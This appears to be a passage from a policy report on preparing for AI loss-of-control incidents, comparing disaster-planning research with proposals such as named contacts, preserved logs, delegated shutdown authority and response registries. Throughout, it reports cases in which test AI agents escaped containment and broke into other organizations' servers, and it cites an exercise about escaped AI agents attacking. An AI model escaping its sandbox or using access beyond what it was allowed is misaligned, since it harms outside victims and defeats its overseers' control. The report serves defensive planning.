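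Abiri thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an alert comes only after something has gone wrong. That will be hard to agree on. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Neither government would have to regulate its companies to name the people who will answer the line and list a few incidents that require a call.

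## Preparations that help responders coordinate

Listing the people who will answer an emergency line is a small preparation, and it fails as soon as one of them changes jobs and nobody updates the list. Disaster sociologists distinguish such a document from the work that keeps it useful, and they have long complained that officials treat the document as if it were preparedness.

### Planning, plans and fantasy documents

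Quarantelli argued for decades that planning is a process, and that the written plan is only one of its products. The process includes meetings, drills, training, agreements between organizations and regular revision. People who take part learn what others can do and whom to ask.

A community can have a plan without this process. The laboratory director who found out two days after an earthquake that he was the emergency health director had a role in a plan, but nobody had included him in the planning. In 2001, New York officials had no plan for losing their operations center, but they had prepared together for other emergencies, and they replaced it.

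Quarantelli also distinguished planning for an event from managing it, and compared the two to strategy and tactics. Good planning makes a good response more likely, but a well-prepared organization can still misread what is happening.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke calls a plan a "fantasy document" when it covers an event that an organization has little experience of and no realistic means of controlling. Such a plan reassures regulators, the public and often the planners themselves, but it doesn't guide anyone's actions. In one of Clarke's examples, the plan for a large oil spill in Alaska promised equipment at the scene within about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the equipment took more than twice that long. BP's later spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses, which don't live there, among the local wildlife,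 presumably because someone had copied the passage from a plan for colder water.

Clarke thought the people who write such documents often extrapolate in good faith from small accidents they can handle to large ones they can't. AI developers could easily do the same, since few of them have much experience of incidents that spread beyond their own machines. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' published safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how to coordinate a response when prevention fails.

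Checking whether a plan is realistic takes fairly little effort. Someone can call the people it names, ask whether they know their part, and then test the step that looks hardest.

### What studies of exercises have measured

Exercises are the usual way to test a plan. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented emergency, while in an operational exercise they carry out some of the work in real time. Researchers often sort the results by the four levels of the Kirkpatrick model: whether participants liked the training, whether they learned anything, whether they later behaved differently, and whether the organization got better results.

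Most studies of tabletop exercises measure participants' reactions or learning, not later behavior or results. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, screened 2,441 records and found 13 studies that met their criteria, only one of them a randomized trial. Ten studies measured reactions, ten measured learning, and eight scored performance during the exercise. Only two measured later behavior, and three measured results.

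Other reviews found similar gaps. Ten of the 15 articles reviewed in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* describe a single exercise. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2014) found little research on whether performance in a simulation supports conclusions about real preparedness. There have been plenty of exercises to study. In *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007) describe running 31 with American health departments in about three years. They evaluated them through participants' own assessments, evaluation forms and after-action reports.

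The best estimate of a preparation's effect is for debriefs, the discussions afterwards in which people review what they just did and why. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples in a 2013 meta-analysis and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average, with a standardized effect of 0.67. If performance follows a bell curve, the average debriefed group did better than about three-quarters of the groups without a debrief. The samples came mostly from ordinary teams and training settings, so the effect in a real emergency could be smaller.

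Real emergencies rarely follow an exercise closely enough to study the connection, but one did in Manchester, England. On March 22, 2017, 108 health care responders talked through an incident with about 400 casualties, using a new plan for distributing patients among hospitals. A week later, an operational exercise simulated a suicide bombing and gun attack at the city's airport, with 187 casualties. On May 22, a suicide bomber attacked the Manchester Arena, killing 22 people and leaving 116 in need of hospital treatment.

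*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed health care staff who had responded to terrorist attacks in 2017. It received 86 replies, 79 of them from people who had responded to the Manchester bombing, 21 of whom were also interviewed. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who hadn't. They also reported more confidence in their roles and better coordination, which they attributed to following plans they had recently practiced.

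This evidence that the exercises improved the response is weaker and less objective than the researchers claim, because their main measures were people's opinions of their own preparation and performance, collected between 11 and 29 weeks after the attack. Staff also chose whether to answer, and those who attended the exercises may have been better prepared to begin with. Many of the tabletop participants, for example, were commanders.

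In 2022, the public inquiry into the bombing described a much worse response outside the hospitals. Firefighters had taken more than two hours to reach the scene, and the police duty officer in charge had been overloaded, a weakness that earlier exercises had exposed. The two findings are compatible because the hospitals had recently practiced the plan they used, while the police had not fixed a known problem. Exercises mainly reveal faults, and someone needs the time and authority to correct them.

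### AI exercises and what became of CISA's playbook

CISA ran the first US government exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024 and a second that September. More than 50 experts met at a Microsoft office in Virginia for the first, according to SecurityWeek. Cisco, which took part in one of the exercises, lists OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, the FBI and the NSA among the other participants. CISA used the second exercise to test a draft playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The playbook, published in January 2025, describes what companies might voluntarily share about an AI security incident and how CISA would pass the information on.

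The first exercise covered incidents that endanger an AI system, the systems it enables or creates, or the information stored on them. OpenAI and the FBI had both practiced for a different kind of AI incident from the one in July 2026, in which the AI system attacked someone else.

CISA now has less capacity to repeat the work. It has lost about a third of its staff under President Trump and scaled back its help to infrastructure operators (McKay, 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). In September it ended six free security assessments because of workload (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). The following month it began a yearlong review of its remaining services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). The agency still helped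 write the October guidance on control incidents. The government's AI Action Plan called in July 2025 for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine, but in November 2026 NIST still listed updating its main response guide as future work.

More recent exercises resemble the incidents of 2026 more closely. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise of 2025, participants played senior US national security officials facing cyberattacks by AI agents that had escaped human control. They found it hard to choose a response before they knew who or what was behind the attacks, much as Hugging Face did a year later. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system failing in a high-stakes setting. Participants in such a short session can discover that nobody knows who may switch the system off, but they can't find out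 whether people would switch it off on a Saturday night with a deadline on Monday.

### The ten practices and other frameworks

The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October contains ten practices, divided into five stages. Most of them match something that went wrong earlier in the year:

| Stage | Practices | A failure of 2026 that they address |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organization | A test had internet access because of a configuration error |
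| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and protecting the monitors | Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents six days before OpenAI's alert |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analyzing evidence; 6. Containing and shutting down the activity | OpenAI let a test continue after an alert on June 27 |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume | OpenAI restarted tests on July 7, and agents got out the next day |
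| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | OpenAI's warning about Medicare went to an inbox for tips |

The technical controls include giving agents only the access their task needs, limiting them to approved network addresses, and discarding the computing environment after one use. The agencies tell developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, a sensible assumption after July. Readiness means setting severity scores, running drills, opening a channel for outside reports, and working with independent auditors.

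NSA (2026) urges every organization that uses such systems to adopt the practices, although the guidance is mainly for those that train or test agents. Most of the ten practices concern what a company does internally. Coordination comes mainly through the last stage, the outside reports and the auditors. The agencies can't make anyone follow the guidance.

*AI Incident Response* (2026), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, covers some of the other organizations. It separates the responsibilities of an AI system's provider from those of its consumers, and covers staff training, communication with regulators and sharing information with the wider community. Separating the responsibilities helps when a company's own chatbot fails and the company and its supplier each expect the other to act. But Hugging Face was neither the provider nor a consumer of the model that broke into its servers.

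Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) identified several of the gaps a year before that intrusion exposed them, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organization RAND. They found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. They recommended escalation procedures with regular training, fast and flexible containment measures, and better coordination between developers, government institutes and other countries. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control over significant resources before anyone notices. That is a good reason to prepare for detection and shutdown first, since most other measures start working only after someone notices the problem.

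Experts broadly agree that coordination deserves attention. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank ways of improving AI security. Sharing information and incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten most important areas. These are opinions from a small group, and some of the researchers disclosed that they work for companies that could profit from the recommendations. Those companies sell testing and monitoring, so the conflict affects the rankings of testing and monitoring more than the rankings of playbooks.

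### Contacts and severity scales

A named contact is a person or staffed desk that another organization can reach with a warning, and an inbound channel is a published way for strangers to send one. Together they address the notification delay. Better contacts would have helped with OpenAI's unread Medicare warning, and with the cloud hosts that PHP's maintainers could reach only through others.

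A website can publish its security contact in a small text file called security.txt, at a standard address where anyone can look for it. The file is free to publish, but a developer would have to pay for staff who can recognize a serious report at any hour. The developer would also receive many poor reports, as PHP's security team has.

Contact details also go out of date, so organizations should test them. England's National Health Service requires hospitals to hold a communication exercise at least every six months, a tabletop exercise every year and a major live exercise every three years, according to Skryabina and colleagues. AI developers and government agencies could copy the communication exercise with little effort by sending a test message and timing the reply.

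Several emergencies, including Conficker and the Medicare breach, support this measure. But these are cases in which contacts mattered or were missing, and nobody has compared similar organizations with and without such contacts.

The person who answers must then decide whom to alert. A shared severity scale lets a stranger convey an event's urgency in one number. The October guidance tells each organization to set its own scores but leaves a common scale to future work. Until there is one, a "level 2" at OpenAI could mean something quite different from a "level 2" at Services Australia.

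Since 1990, the nuclear industry has had a common scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7. Each step up represents an event roughly ten times as severe. The scale has helped officials explain accidents, but it has been less reliable as an early signal. Japanese authorities first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, then at level 5, and didn't raise it to level 7 until a month after it began.

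An AI scale would have the same weakness if it scored only known damage. On July 11, nobody could have known the full damage at Hugging Face. A second score for how bad the event could become, updated as evidence arrives, would help more in the first hours. The scale would be easy to write, but companies would argue over scores that triggered legal duties or frightened investors.

### Logs and the authority to stop

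Preserved logs address the attribution delay. They are records of what agents and systems did, stored where they can't be deleted by the agents or during a hurried cleanup. OpenAI traced its agents to Hugging Face because responders had kept the files from an outside account, and Anthropic found the January intrusion in old transcripts. Without these records, neither company could have reconstructed what happened, however willing it was to tell people.

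Storing logs probably costs less than reviewing them. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a common price for cloud storage, the 50 petabytes that OpenAI is searching would cost about $1 million a month to keep. OpenAI says it spends that much on two days of review. Logs also contain customers' private material and working credentials, so a large archive attracts thieves. Developers could limit this risk by deleting routine records on a schedule, which they would suspend as soon as an alert arrives. The schedule must allow for slow detection, since Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its cases.

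Delegated shutdown authority lets a specific person, often a fairly junior one, stop an activity without asking anyone. It addresses failures like the one on June 27, when OpenAI let its test continue.

If a pause costs C and an agent that gets loose would do damage worth H, a pause makes sense whenever the probability of a real problem is above C divided by H. For example, if a pause costs $50,000 and the damage would be $5 million, staff should pause at anything over a 1% chance. Managers can estimate these amounts beforehand and turn the result into a rule, since somebody on call can't do so in the middle of the night. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, recommends preparing a decision tree that sets out what staff can isolate without breaking live services and what doing nothing would cost.

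In 2012, a faulty software update made the trading firm Knight Capital's systems send out millions of unintended stock orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the firm had no procedures to guide its staff in such a situation. The staff tried to repair the software while it was still trading, and one of their attempts made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. This was ordinary software, and staff would have needed to understand almost nothing about the fault to stop it immediately.

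Delegating the authority to pause leads to false alarms. If half of the pauses turn out to be unnecessary, researchers will press for a higher threshold, and a manager may start to punish people who use their authority. OpenAI's new rule of pausing by default therefore requires the company to accept losing some days to unnecessary pauses.

### A forensic model and mutual aid

A vetted forensic model is an AI model that an organization has already tested, approved and arranged to run on computers it controls, so that the organization can analyze an attack even if a commercial provider blocks the material. Hugging Face had to look for a model during its response. In a readiness checklist, SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, asks whether a company whose provider blocks the material could switch models "without a procurement cycle". SANS also asks whether the company's plan covers an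 intrusion by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call and what to request.

The evidence for this measure is Hugging Face's own estimate of the time it saved. Smaller organizations may find the hardware too expensive for something they hope never to use. Commercial providers could help by approving certain investigators in advance, though the victim would then have to send its data to the provider. Either way, the model should preferably come from a developer that isn't under investigation, whereas METR used a model from the developer under investigation.

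Mutual aid is an agreement to lend staff and equipment in an emergency, on terms settled beforehand. All 50 US states belong to the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which determines who pays, who is liable for mistakes and whether a nurse's license from one state counts in another. States sent about 66,000 people through the compact after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, although nobody knows how many would have come without it.

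A similar agreement for AI incidents could provide a few days of an investigator's time and some computing power to the victims least able to help themselves, such as a wiki owner or a town council. The donors would presumably be large technology companies, and a victim might hesitate to let a competitor, or the developer whose agent had broken in, examine its servers. The agreement could let the victim choose among donors and forbid them to keep the victim's data.

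Mutual aid also works poorly when everyone needs it at once, as they might if one flaw affected thousands of sites. States far from a hurricane have staff to spare, but distance doesn't protect sites on the internet from a shared flaw. The SANS checklist suggests practicing for two or more serious incidents in the same week.

### Protection and access for outside researchers

When outside researchers look for incidents, a developer could sue them for breaking its terms of use or close their accounts. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer two kinds of safe harbor. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows agreed disclosure rules. A technical safe harbor protects researchers from losing their accounts for such research.

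Security researchers already have some protection of this kind. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research as hacking. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or private companies, and a developer's safe harbor binds only that developer. A volunteer who probed someone else's private server for traces of agents could still be in legal trouble despite both protections, which is probably appropriate.

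Giving outsiders permission to look for flaws can be very productive. In 2016 the Defense Department invited about 1,400 people to test some of its public websites. They found 138 valid flaws, and the program cost about $150,000, or roughly $1,100 per flaw. The department also paid rewards, so the result doesn't show how much legal protection contributed on its own.

People inside organizations need protection too. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's handling of the wiki incident came from unnamed insiders, and Somani and colleagues recommend official disclosure channels and whistleblower safeguards for developers' employees. Aviation has a good precedent in NASA, which has collected more than two million confidential safety reports from pilots and others since 1976. People who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA can't punish them,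 which probably makes it easier to trust than the regulator would be. The system doesn't protect people who report crimes or accidents, and an AI version would need similar exceptions so that a company couldn't excuse a serious breach by reporting it.

Access terms determine what an invited investigator may see. METR and OpenAI agreed on theirs within a day. Terms agreed in advance would therefore not have saved much time, but they could have widened the investigation by letting METR's team choose which period to examine and follow leads outside it.

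### Declaring responses in advance

Even well-prepared organizations can have incompatible plans. Hugging Face might plan to report an intrusion to the police, while a developer plans to wait for a call from the victim. Each plan is reasonable, but if both organizations follow their plans, neither contacts the other.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to expose such gaps. It would work as follows:

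1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a library of emergency scenarios.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file an "if-then" plan, with the threshold at which they would act, the action and the resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the filings and points out gaps, overlaps and incompatible steps.
4. Drills and real incidents lead to changes in the scenarios and plans.

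Companies with good plans could receive lighter regulation, public computing time or eligibility for government contracts. They might also post a bond that they would lose if their threshold was met and they failed to act. The scenarios could be public while the plans remained confidential, since the plans could help an attacker.

The proposal borrows from existing arrangements. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear authorities share a vocabulary for classifying accidents. Mengesha also cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how much was needed, even though they all preferred the cooperative outcome. These experiments support a registry only indirectly, because the players were uncertain about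 the danger itself, while a registry would mostly reduce uncertainty about how other people will respond.

Mengesha acknowledges that companies would resist public thresholds, because they would carry the burdens while the benefits are spread across society. Public thresholds limit managers' freedom and weaken their position in negotiations. The wrong threshold produces either repeated false alarms or a late response, and somebody has to keep the indicators up to date.

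A registry that rewards well-written plans could also fill up with fantasy documents. Companies would have the incentive Clarke described to write convincingly, and government contracts would add to it. Drills would be the best protection, especially if the authority chose the scenario and gave little notice. It would make sense to start with a few companies and one scenario, such as an intrusion by an agent of unknown origin, before building an institution around the idea.

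### Does planning crowd out improvisation?

People who have rehearsed one response may be slower to invent another. Dynes and Aguirre found that organizations run by fixed rules have trouble with unfamiliar tasks and volunteers, and the men at Mann Gulch fell back on the response they had practiced most. People also tend to prepare for the last emergency. A developer that spends 2027 rehearsing for another intrusion like the one at Hugging Face may be slow to recognize an agent that moves money.

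The evidence mostly suggests that preparation helps responders improvise. Staff who had taken part in the Manchester exercises reported modifying the response as it went along and supporting colleagues who hadn't attended. The fire department that Bigley and Roberts studied improvised well because its crews had trained together and used the same terms. These are observations of people who had prepared for related emergencies, and they don't prove that planning is harmless in any amount.

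Contacts, logs, a spare model and mutual aid give responders more options in any incident. Fixed thresholds and mandatory steps reduce their options, which is justified where hesitation is the main danger, as with stopping a test. Fixed rules would be a mistake for deciding whom to warn, since no list written in 2025 would have included the host of a German wiki. Planners can also practice improvising, for example in an exercise that cuts off the main communication channel halfway through or reveals that the attacker everyone had been tracking was a participant's own agent.

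The list below ranks the preparations by strength of evidence, not by the order in which to adopt them. Contacts and logs are worth having even on modest evidence because they are useful in almost any incident. None of these measures has been tested under controlled conditions in a real AI incident.

| Preparation | Strength of evidence | Best support | Main gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint exercises, with debriefs | Moderate | Controlled studies of debriefs; the Manchester survey | Few studies of behavior in real emergencies | Staff time, and fixing the faults found |
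| Mutual aid | Moderate for disasters, untested for AI | About 66,000 people sent after two hurricanes | No comparison without an agreement | Low until someone calls for help |
| Legal protection and access terms | Moderate for protection, weak for access | Aviation reporting; the Defense Department's invitation to hackers | Effects of rewards and permission are hard to separate | Companies lose some control over disclosure |
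| Named contacts and inbound channels | Weak to moderate | Repeated failures without them, including the Medicare breach | Case evidence only | Staff to answer and sort reports |
| Delegated shutdown authority | Weak to moderate | Knight Capital; OpenAI's decision of June 27 | Few cases, and false alarms rarely become public | Interrupted work |
| Preserved logs | Weak to moderate | Attribution of the Hugging Face intrusion | Case evidence only | Storage, review and privacy risks |
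| Shared severity scales | Weak | Long use in the nuclear industry | Early scores can be badly wrong | Agreement on definitions |
| Vetted forensic model | Weak | Hugging Face's own estimate | One unusually capable victim | Hardware and skilled staff |
| Registry of response plans | Very weak | Analogies with health and nuclear rules | Nobody has tried it for AI | High, for companies and the authority |
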